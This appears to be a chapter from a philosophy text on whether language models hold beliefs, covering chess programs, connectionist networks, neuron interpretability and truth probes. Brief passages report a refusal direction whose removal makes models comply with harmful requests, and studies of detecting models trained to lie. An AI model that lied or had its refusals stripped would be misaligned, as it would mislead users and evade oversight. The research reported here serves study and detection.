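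Such a tendency could arise in a program that adds up the value of its pieces and adds a small bonus for every square they can move to. After both players have moved their king's pawns forward two squares, White's queen can reach four squares. From g4, it could reach fourteen. Moving a knight to f3 instead would give the knight only two more squares and take three away from the queen. If the program looks one move ahead, it will therefore tend to bring its queen out, though its code has no rule about queens or openings. To remove the tendency, a programmer would have to change the bonus, which would also change how the program used its rooks and bishops.

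Predictions based on a belief or intention succeed if the system's responses fit together, whether a single inner state with that content makes them fit or several mechanisms that are about other things do. So the success of the predictions does not show that such a state exists.

Fodor gave the same answer as he did about elephants on Jupiter, that an attitude needs an explicit representation only if it plays a part in reasoning. The chess program explicitly represents the positions and moves it reasons about. It never reasons from the premise that bringing the queen out early is good, so Fodor could say that its rules lead it to do this without its ever thinking that it should.

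The program's "preference" also has fewer connections to other attitudes than a person's. If a tournament offered a prize for keeping the queen on its starting square until move ten, a player who liked to bring it out early could weigh the prize against the habit, but the program could not. Dennett's example shows that we can usefully describe a system as having an attitude that nothing inside it represents, but it is weaker evidence that a preference with all the usual connections could exist without being represented.

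AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a harder case for Fodor, because its reasoning is for choosing between moves. It combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates the player's prospects and suggests moves worth trying. The search simulates these moves, gets the network's estimate for each new position, and uses it to update the scores of the moves that led there. AlphaZero then normally plays the move that the search has explored most.

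Suppose the network at first rates move A at 0.50 and move B at 0.60. The search then finds a strong reply to B, and after several hundred positions the average scores are 0.66 for A and 0.41 for B, so AlphaZero plays A. Its preference is now explicit in one sense, because the program holds a score for each move. But its reasons are spread over hundreds of positions, and no single item need mean that A is better because B exposes the king. Before the search, nothing recorded that A was better, and the network's estimate favoured B. Yet AlphaZero was already disposed to choose A in this position, and only the whole procedure explains why.

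A representationalist can reply that AlphaZero had no preference until it had done the search, just as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that people don't believe there are fewer than 127 planets until they work it out. This reply is consistent, but it rules out many of the lasting preferences we would naturally attribute to a chess player.

Smith and colleagues describe a similar case involving a pattern across many games. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it can attack. A chess program might do this so often that opponents learn to expect it, although each attack comes from a separate search and the program has no internal feature for discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues don't find it very plausible that language models work in exactly this way, but they suggest that a model reasoning in its activations instead of in words might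 do something similar.

### Not everything can be written down

There is also a general reason to think that some knowledge must be tacit. Suppose that a chess player decides how to move a knight by consulting an inner statement of the rule. Applying that statement to the board also takes skill. If she could apply it only by consulting a second statement about how to apply the first, she would need a third for the second, and she would never move. So she must be able to do some things without consulting instructions. Ryle used this kind of regress to argue against the idea that people act intelligently only by first consulting rules. Lewis Carroll had made a similar point about logic in 1895, in a story about a tortoise who won't draw a conclusion until Achilles has written down every rule that permits it.

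The regress shows that some know-how must be tacit, but it doesn't show which know-how is tacit. In an ordinary computer, the program and its data are explicit, but the circuits carry out instructions without a stored description of how to do so. Fodor could accept this, because he thought the rules of thinking might be built into the brain in the same way. So the regress refutes the claim that every ability depends on a stored description, but it leaves open whether Mara has a record of when the shop shuts.

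Ryle's story about the university gives us a reason to doubt that we should be looking for a record at all. A visitor who has seen the colleges and still asks to see the university makes what Ryle calls a "category mistake", because the university is the way everything he has seen is organised, not another building. Looking for the belief that explains Mara's errands and answers might be the same sort of mistake.

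If the visitor had asked where the university kept its list of students, someone could have sent him to a particular office. Representationalists think beliefs are more like that list than like the university, and the analogy doesn't show that they're wrong. To find out whether Mara's brain contains anything like the list, we would have to investigate how it works.

### Sixteen sentences and a seventeenth

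Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that we ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states with contents, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another. They call this "propositional modularity" and illustrate it with three examples. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want both to send some e-mail and to see her assistant, but go to the office for only one of these reasons. Inspector Clouseau may know that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train has stopped running, but use only one of these facts to infer that the butler is lying. Ramsey and colleagues argue that if the brain contains no such separate states, there may be no beliefs. Propositional modularity is compatible with holism, since they accept that Henry couldn't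 have his belief about the keys without knowing something about cars and refrigerators.

They then built a network that doesn't fit this picture. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit, and its task was to tell true sentences from false ones. Each sentence went in as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111. They trained it on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until it gave an output above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the sixteen training sentences.

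If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights, plus five constants, one for each hidden or output unit. An input of 0 contributes nothing, so "Dogs have fur", which turns on eight inputs, uses only half of the 64 weights leading to the hidden units. But "Dogs have paws" and "Cats have fur" each turn on six of the same eight inputs. The three answers therefore depend on largely the same weights, and no group of weights is used for only one sentence.

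Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of the first network in many places, but no particular difference represented the fact about eggs. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because they trained the second network separately, and networks that start with different random weights can end up with different weights even after learning the same sentences. Teaching the extra sentence to the first network would be a better way to find out what learning about eggs changes.

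The argument from the network to the nonexistence of beliefs goes roughly as follows:

1. If there are beliefs, they are separate states that can be active or idle one at a time.
2. Networks like this one have no such states.
3. So if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues do not claim it is true, because they take no position on whether human memory works this way. They also point out that anyone sure that people have beliefs can use the argument in reverse, to conclude that human memory works differently.

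The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but not that there were no planets. Chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues think that we should likewise conclude that there are no beliefs if memory turns out to have no separate parts for them. They admit that there is no exact measure of how different two things must be before we should draw such a conclusion, and that the decision is a matter of judgment.

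### Did belief ever require separate parts?

Some critics replied that the network does have a separate state for each sentence. When it receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point, so perhaps that point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last and that people have many beliefs at once. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the network has only one pattern of activation at a time and loses it when the next sentence arrives.

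The critics could say instead that the lasting belief is the network's *disposition* to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that this disposition lasts, but they argue that it cannot do what Clouseau's beliefs do. Clouseau used his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel. When the network responds to one sentence, it also has dispositions to respond to others, and it makes no sense to ask which of those helped to produce this response.

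This seems right about their network, which evaluates one sentence at a time and never reasons from several. It may not apply to a network that reaches a conclusion in stages. If we could interrupt such a network and remove what it had worked out about the train, while leaving what it had worked out about the hotel, we could test which of the two its conclusion depended on. The network's lasting knowledge might be spread over shared weights and still produce separate temporary states with different effects.

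Others denied that common-sense psychology includes any claims about the architecture of the mind. Bogdan argues that it is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, not an early theory of how the mind works inside. If so, finding that the mind has no separate parts for beliefs can't refute everyday psychology. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that failing to confirm the everyday view doesn't show that it is false. Quantum physics doesn't confirm our ordinary view of tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are none.

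The stories about Alice and Clouseau do suggest that common sense requires *some* separation between attitudes. We can ask whether Alice went in for the e-mail or for her assistant, and expect an answer. But when Cynthia goes to the fridge, hardly anyone expects to learn whether she went because of her belief about beer or her belief about Lucky Lager. So common sense seems to require that very different reasons can work separately, but not that there is a separate item for every belief we could name. A mind could meet this weaker requirement even if its beliefs shared a good deal of machinery.

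Ramsey and colleagues acknowledged that their argument would face a serious problem if someone found that networks like theirs store propositions separately in some hidden way. Methods such as ROME partly succeed in finding such storage, but their edits often leave related answers unchanged, so they haven't isolated everything we would count as believing that Paris is the capital of France.

### Four ways to connect an attitude with a mechanism

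Chess programs and toy networks show that an attitude may have no matching inner item, but there are possibilities between a perfect match and none. Suppose a language model reliably tells people that the corner shop shuts at six. Our descriptions of its attitudes could relate to its inner workings in at least four ways.

In the simplest case, one direction in the model's activations would stand for the claim about the shop, and changing it would change the model's answers and advice together. The closest real example is a direction that controls refusal, which Andy Arditi and colleagues found in several chat models in 2024. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

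An attitude may also break down into simpler ones. To deceive a customer about when the shop closes, a model would have to predict what the customer will think, keep track of the truth and pursue some goal. Each of these might have its own inner state even if deception as a whole had none. Researchers would then have to find the parts and learn how they work together.

Or the model might have several mechanisms for the same job. One might produce the answer to "When does it close?", another the answer to "Is it open at half past six?", and a third might take over if either failed. Someone who found and removed one mechanism could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the belief, or that the mechanism had nothing to do with it. Before concluding that there were three mechanisms, one should also check whether a more abstract description fits them all, as Lewis advises about the calculators.

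Finally, the attitude might emerge from simpler processes with no counterpart among them, like a glider in the Game of Life or a chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. It would still be real in Dennett's sense and could be useful for prediction. But knowing everything about each part separately would not reveal it, and we might have to run the system to see how it behaves.

A model could have attitudes of all four kinds, so it is risky to assume from one success, such as finding a direction for refusing, that deception or a long-term goal will have a direction too.

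### Is everything in a network a direction?

Much research on language models has relied on a version of that assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions in their activations. There is plenty of evidence for this, including the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. The strong form is that networks represent everything they use this way, so all their computation consists of combining and changing such directions.

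A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction. For example, three arrows of length 1 can lie on a flat page 120 degrees apart, each standing for one concept. If the network's state matches one arrow, it measures 1 along that arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, so two numbers are enough to identify which of the three concepts is present. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. If all three are present equally, they cancel out. Researchers call this superposition. To undo it, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time.

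Many researchers also assumed that each direction would have one meaning that people could understand. Together with the strong hypothesis, this implies that a long enough list of directions would describe the whole model. People could then hope to make a model safe by checking every item on the list. The Anthropic researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge direction trained an autoencoder with room for 34 million features, and thought there might be many more to find.

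But a longer list is not always more accurate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, which takes six directions. A larger autoencoder might list nine, one for each coloured shape, such as "red circle" and "blue square", although the network never uses these combinations as units. With enough room, it could have a separate entry for every example it had seen. Some of the real directions might also make no sense by themselves. A programmer who found a number that decreased by one at each step would need to know the rest of the program to see that it was counting the customers still to be served.

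There is also evidence that some representations are not single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes four days after Saturday. This counts against the strong hypothesis, but it does not support tacit representation, because the circle represents the days explicitly.

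The regress is a more serious problem. Suppose that a model recognises Arabic because a direction for Arabic becomes active. We still have to explain how the model activates that direction at the right times. It might only detect the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar. These are very different abilities, and calling the direction "Arabic" doesn't tell us which the model has. If understanding always consisted in activating a direction that already had the right meaning, nothing would give the direction its meaning. So the strong hypothesis looks wrong, at least when it says that meaningful directions explain everything a model understands. A more modest version, which says only that directions are the format in which the network computes, survives this objection, though the circle of days still counts against it.

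Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to break models into understandable components and explain how these interact. It now gives more attention to immediate safety problems and to describing models' thinking at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour, so the change doesn't show that the earlier approach has failed.

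### Neurons that make more sense than expected

In the autumn of 2026, several studies suggested that networks had more explicit structure than researchers had thought, and that much of it could be found without an autoencoder. Researchers had thought individual neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread such cases, and that this neuron was responding to a V shape found in both.

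Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Apparently unrelated responses often developed from one another during training. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one subject or several.

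In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such claims on a different model. In this model too, many neurons had little effect at any given moment. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons they tested, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's strong responses usually serve a small number of functions, not that every neuron means one thing.

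How far this simplicity extends is still in dispute. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Readable parts may therefore add up to a process that nobody can follow. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work inside. This could be true even if most neurons have a recognisable job, because someone can know what each neuron does without understanding what they do together.

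### Concepts are not yet beliefs

The study most directly relevant to belief came from Anthropic in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the name "John" in answer to both a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

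The "John" neuron has a clear meaning, but it is not the belief that John wrote the fourth Gospel. It contributes just as much to an answer about software. It might also be active when the model denies that John wrote the Gospel, or writes a story in which a character thinks he did. A belief needs a whole proposition, in which John is the author and the Gospel is what he wrote, and the model has to treat that proposition as true. Chalmers's example about killing humans raises this difficulty, and probes designed to detect truth are meant to address part of it.

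The same goes for preferences. A chess network might have a neuron that responded only to queens in the centre of the board. To show that this neuron was part of a preference for bringing the queen out, we would have to find that its activity made such moves more likely, that it competed with other considerations, and that it changed when the network learned that the move was bad. The neuron could equally help the network detect the danger of such moves.

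Shone and Dunlap's work on facts also suggests a correction to Ramsey and colleagues' picture, because it shows that a network can distribute what it knows over many parts and still have parts that people can understand. Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with networks that spread each fact over many weights and had no hidden units that stood for anything in particular. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong, so the knowledge is spread out, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

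Ramsey and colleagues had allowed for another kind of network, in which particular units stand for particular features. A strong connection from one such unit to another, they said, might be taken to represent the proposition that whenever the first feature is present, so is the second. A language model whose neurons have clear meanings may be closer to this. Its knowledge of the Gospel could lie in the connections that lead from the question to "John". Representationalists could call these connections, taken together, the model's stored belief. But Shone and Dunlap find that models recall facts by several paths, and, as with the "John" neuron, a path can share parts with paths to unrelated facts. To say which connections make up the belief about the Gospel, we would have to pick out those that help the model answer and reason as someone with that belief would.

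## What researchers find when they look for beliefs in a language model's activations

A neuron for a concept such as "John" isn't a belief, so researchers looking for a model's beliefs have searched its activations for something that marks whole sentences as true or false. If they found it, they could check whether the model accepted any given sentence, regardless of what it went on to write.

### Fitting a direction for truth

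The usual tool is a linear probe. Training one takes four steps:

1. Collect sentences whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each as true or false.
2. Give each sentence to the model and record the activations of one layer at the last word, where the model has taken in the whole sentence.
3. Find a direction along which the activations for true sentences extend further than those for false ones.
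4. Test the direction on sentences that played no part in step 3.

Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations average (3, 1) for the true sentences and (1, 2) for the false ones. The simplest direction to use is the difference between the averages, (2, −1). The probe scores a sentence by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the direction and adding the results. The midpoint between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 2.5, which can serve as the dividing line. A new sentence with activations (2.5, 0.5) scores 4.5, so the probe classifies it as true. One with activations (1, 1) scores 1, so the probe classifies it as false.

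A probe might do well in step 4 only because the true sentences use different words from the false ones, or because it is powerful enough to learn the answer from almost any numbers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone predicts truth little better than guessing on most of the standard sets of sentences. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested the second explanation by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. They measured how often a probe ranks a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1 on the trained one. The trained model's activations therefore contain something that separates these true sentences from the false ones, but it is harder to show that it is what the model takes to be true.

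### Searching without labels

People supply the labels, so a probe may learn what people accept instead of what the model does. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels by relying on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes–no question into two statements, one for each answer. A probe gives the "yes" statement a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" statement a probability p⁻. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training looks for a direction that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

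(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations for the "yes" statements from those of each "yes" statement, and did the same for the "no" statements, to stop the probe from merely detecting which word a statement ended with.

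Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. In another test, the researchers showed a model several wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's stayed above 80. The method therefore seemed able to find out what a model knew even when it wrote something false.

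But the loss doesn't depend on which statement is true. A probe that gave the false statement 0.9 and the true one 0.2 would also have a loss of 0.05. The method finds a consistent way to divide statements into two groups, and researchers need other evidence to show that the division is between true and false.

### What happened when the sentences contained "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B. They first rebuilt a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled sentences, which included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the sentences contained negations. In one test, five of the six probes did worse than chance. Adding the positive versions of the same facts and several hundred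 negated sentences about companies to the training set helped surprisingly little.

The probes trained without labels had very low loss, but they were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, when 50 was the lowest possible score. A probe can reach zero loss by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one, since the scores for a sentence and its negation then add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some of their more complex probes had learned to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, despite the step meant to prevent this.

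They think these failures reflect a general problem. Researchers can only label sentences about settled matters, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Consistency doesn't single out truth either, because what most Westerners believe may be just as consistent.

Later work has weakened the evidence from negation. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but the probes clearly did better on more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that the probes failed because the weaker models didn't represent truth consistently, not because the probes were flawed.

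Results also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on positive sentences were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they were almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, the same method worked on both. One natural explanation is that the early layers represent whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, and the model processes the "not" later.

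However, a reversed score doesn't have to involve truth. *How High Is 0.6?* describes a predictor that was given only the words of each sentence, trained on sentences about cities and tested on their negations. It was right 35 per cent of the time because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries, and negation reversed their labels.

So the inability to handle "not" is no longer a good objection to probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's general worry remains, and the most demanding tests support it. When Cooney and colleagues moved from models told to lie to models trained to lie, the median accuracy of methods that read activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65.

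### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers had applied too low a standard to the states they found. They propose that a state is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. We credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it succeeds, and beliefs that were mostly false would explain little of that success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring only that the readings be reasonable given what the model had read, which is closer to Lewis's version, but reasonableness is much harder to test. The condition can't apply to every subject. If training has made a model accept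 that cakes bake at 450°F, a good probe should classify that false claim as one the model accepts.

Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If a sentence is read as true, its negation should be read as false. "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same reading as "Proust was French and Paris is in France", and "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

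Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects, so a probe trained on cities should also work for numbers or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that language models don't meet this requirement. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that positive and negative sentences about cities could have different directions for truth.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the state when it generates text, as a person relies on a belief. A probe can meet the first condition and fail this one. Suppose a model has two activations, with values (3, 2) for "Umbrellas keep people dry" and (−3, −2) for "Newspapers keep people drier than umbrellas". The first number reflects how often similar claims appeared in the encyclopedias the model was trained on, and nothing later in the network depends on it. The second determines what the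 model recommends on a rainy day.

A probe that reads only the first number classifies both sentences correctly and might do the same for thousands of others. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a test in which we change such numbers and the model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for someone who wants to stay dry. In this example, if we change the first number for the first sentence from 3 to −3, the probe classifies the sentence as false, but the model still recommends an umbrella. If we change the second number from 2 to −2 instead, the model recommends a newspaper.

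To test for use, researchers need evidence about the model's behaviour and some view of its goals, because beliefs guide action only together with desires. To test for coherence, they also have to look beyond a single state, at how the model treats many related sentences. These two conditions include much of what functionalists and holists say a belief needs, although Herrmann and Levinstein start by looking inside the model.

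Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require inner representations of truth. Their reason for looking inside language models is practical. They thought the models offered little behaviour to study but unusually good access to their workings. The first point is somewhat weaker now that models have begun to carry out long tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity for a practical reason too. If a model tracked truth one way for numbers and another way for cities, they would allow that it had beliefs in some sense, but those beliefs would be much harder to read.

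### Real representations

Goldstein and Levinstein reached only a tentative verdict on whether language models have stable dispositions to act, but they are confident that the models have real inner representations. They argue that language models meet the central conditions of each of the main theories of what makes a state represent something, including informational, causal, structural and teleological theories. If they are right, the case for inner representations doesn't depend on first settling how symbols get their meaning.

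Some of the best evidence comes from a network, described by Chalmers, that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. Probes could identify from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When the researchers changed the activations that stood for a black tile on square e4 into those for a white one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile there. The activations therefore carried information about the square, and the network used that information to choose moves. Training presumably produced them because they helped with that task, which is the kind of history a teleological theory requires.

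Othello is an easy case, since the sequence of moves determines the whole board. A model trained on text about shops and governments has to infer much more from less orderly evidence. The results also don't show that every representation is a belief, since a player who wonders what would happen if square e4 were white represents it as white without believing that it is.

### Logging a system's thoughts

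Chalmers proposes "thought logging". A thought logger would use the computational facts about a system, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, to list its propositional attitudes as they changed. In his example, the log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 would win, and the resulting goal of moving the queen there. If a system has endlessly many beliefs, no log could list them all, so Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or the attitudes that matter most. A more ambitious log would also show which attitudes were the reasons for others.

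Current tools are better at listing concepts than at identifying beliefs. A list containing "shop", "shut" and "six" would fit both a model that believes the shop shuts at six and one that wants it to. Some items on such a list may not be concepts the model is using. Chalmers mentions a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, so the feature may reflect a habit rather than a thought.

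Researchers have made some progress in detecting propositions as well as concepts. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the model had linked to which country. Together the probes could detect the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, not just the concepts "Greg" and "Italy". They didn't show what attitude the model took to the proposition, such as belief or desire. Researchers can train a probe for belief when they know which sentences are true, but they have no comparable list of what a model wants.

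Chalmers would choose between interpretations by combining two ideas from theories of content. The first, information, is that a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those of training. The second, use, is that a state represents what it leads the system to deal with. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves several interpretations open.

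How a model uses a state also helps researchers tell whether it is a belief or a goal. A state about the shop's closing time is working as a belief if it leads the model to plan Mara's errand around six o'clock, and more like a goal if it leads the model to write to the shopkeeper asking them to close earlier. As with Ines and Omar, researchers would have to work out the model's beliefs and goals together, and in 2025 Chalmers expected the project to take decades.

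### A map that can find anything

Experiments like the one on Othello are more convincing than probes alone, because they change a state and check what happens. But they need a map from the network's activations to what they are supposed to represent, and the findings depend on how flexible that map is allowed to be.

Suppose a model completes "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". It might use an algorithm that first works out whether the giver was named first or second and then chooses the other person. To test this, researchers find the part of the activations that the map identifies with the first step. They copy that part from a sentence in which the giver is named first into the sentence about the mango. If the model uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

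Most researchers allow only linear maps, which read variables off as directions or sets of directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof makes several assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that some setting of each layer would produce each possible output. Roughly, because each input produces its own activations, a flexible enough map can assign those activations whatever value the algorithm needs for that input.

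Sutter and colleagues then tried this on Pythia, a family of small language models. With a flexible map, the algorithm about givers scored 100 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. It also fitted the smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the largest model was fully trained. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a flexible map will work on inputs it hasn't seen, but the researchers measured these scores on sentences they had kept out of the map's training.

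The result resembles Balcarras's argument that if any relation may count, a speaker knows countless grammars. Functionalists replied that only natural relations count. Requiring maps to be linear is a similar restriction, with the advantage that researchers can apply it. But a network may not represent everything linearly, and some representations, such as the circle of days, need more than one direction. Researchers may miss beliefs if they allow only simple maps, but complicated maps may lead them to attribute beliefs the model doesn't have. Comparison with an untrained network, as in Bao and colleagues' test, is a useful safeguard, because if a method finds the same belief in random weights, its result is not evidence that the trained model has that belief.

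### Do these states guide what a model does?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested something close to Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. They asked models questions such as what the capital of France is, and added a false claim that it was New York. The models reasoned in writing before answering. To see which answer was stronger inside a model as it reasoned, they took its activations at many points and inserted them into a separate run, in which the model had to continue a sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about". They subtracted the rate at which the continuations mentioned New York from the rate at which they mentioned Paris, so a positive result means that Paris was stronger.

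For Gemma-3 27B, the typical result was 0.45 for the plain question and 0.34 when the prompt only mentioned that New York is a city. When the prompt asserted that New York was the capital, the result fell to −0.35. It was −0.22 if the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 if it came from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Llama-3.3 70B's results moved in the same directions but still favoured Paris on average.

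The researchers then strengthened the answer that the model hadn't chosen by adding activations that encoded it, both for factual questions and for puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The balance between the two possible answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Adding unrelated activations had no similar effect.

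This is good evidence that the states help to cause the answers, but it doesn't settle whether they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that arises in response to the input, and they state that it need not be what the model holds to be true. New York became strongest in Gemma, at −0.49, when the prompt told the model to treat the user as the final authority. A person who obeyed that instruction would have New York in mind, and it would guide her answer, but she could still believe that the capital was Paris.

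### What Anna believes about the cup

A model also has to represent other people's beliefs. If it reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is actually red, it should answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models with 7 and 14 billion weights keep beliefs like Anna's separate from reality. They copied small parts of a model's activations for one text into its activations for another and observed how its answers changed.

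They found two mechanisms. The first is a "slot" that holds the colour. The directions they had found by changing answers about Anna's belief had 87 to 95 per cent as much control over answers about the real cup, so the slot doesn't mark a colour as believed or real. The second mechanism operates at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. To test it, the researchers took activations from a text about another object, which someone believed to be a third colour, and inserted them into a question about the real cup. Every time, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the third colour. Inserting activations from a text about reality had the opposite effect.

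The switches for belief and reality were largely separate. Using the wrong one produced at most 28 per cent of the right one's effect. In one model, removing the switch for belief reduced correct answers about Anna from 96 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Steele and colleagues used linear maps and compared the results with random directions, partly to answer the objection from Sutter and colleagues. The sentences all came from a few simple templates, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to a novel.

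A simple probe might have misled researchers here. In one of the models, a probe trained on the activations at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. Yet the slot that controlled the answer at that point did not distinguish between the two. As in the umbrella example, researchers can read a distinction from a set of activations without having found the part the model uses to make it.

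A model can represent Anna as believing that the cup is blue without believing it itself, just as a biographer can describe a flat-earther's beliefs without sharing them. The model may not believe that the cup is red either, because that is only what the text presents as real. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

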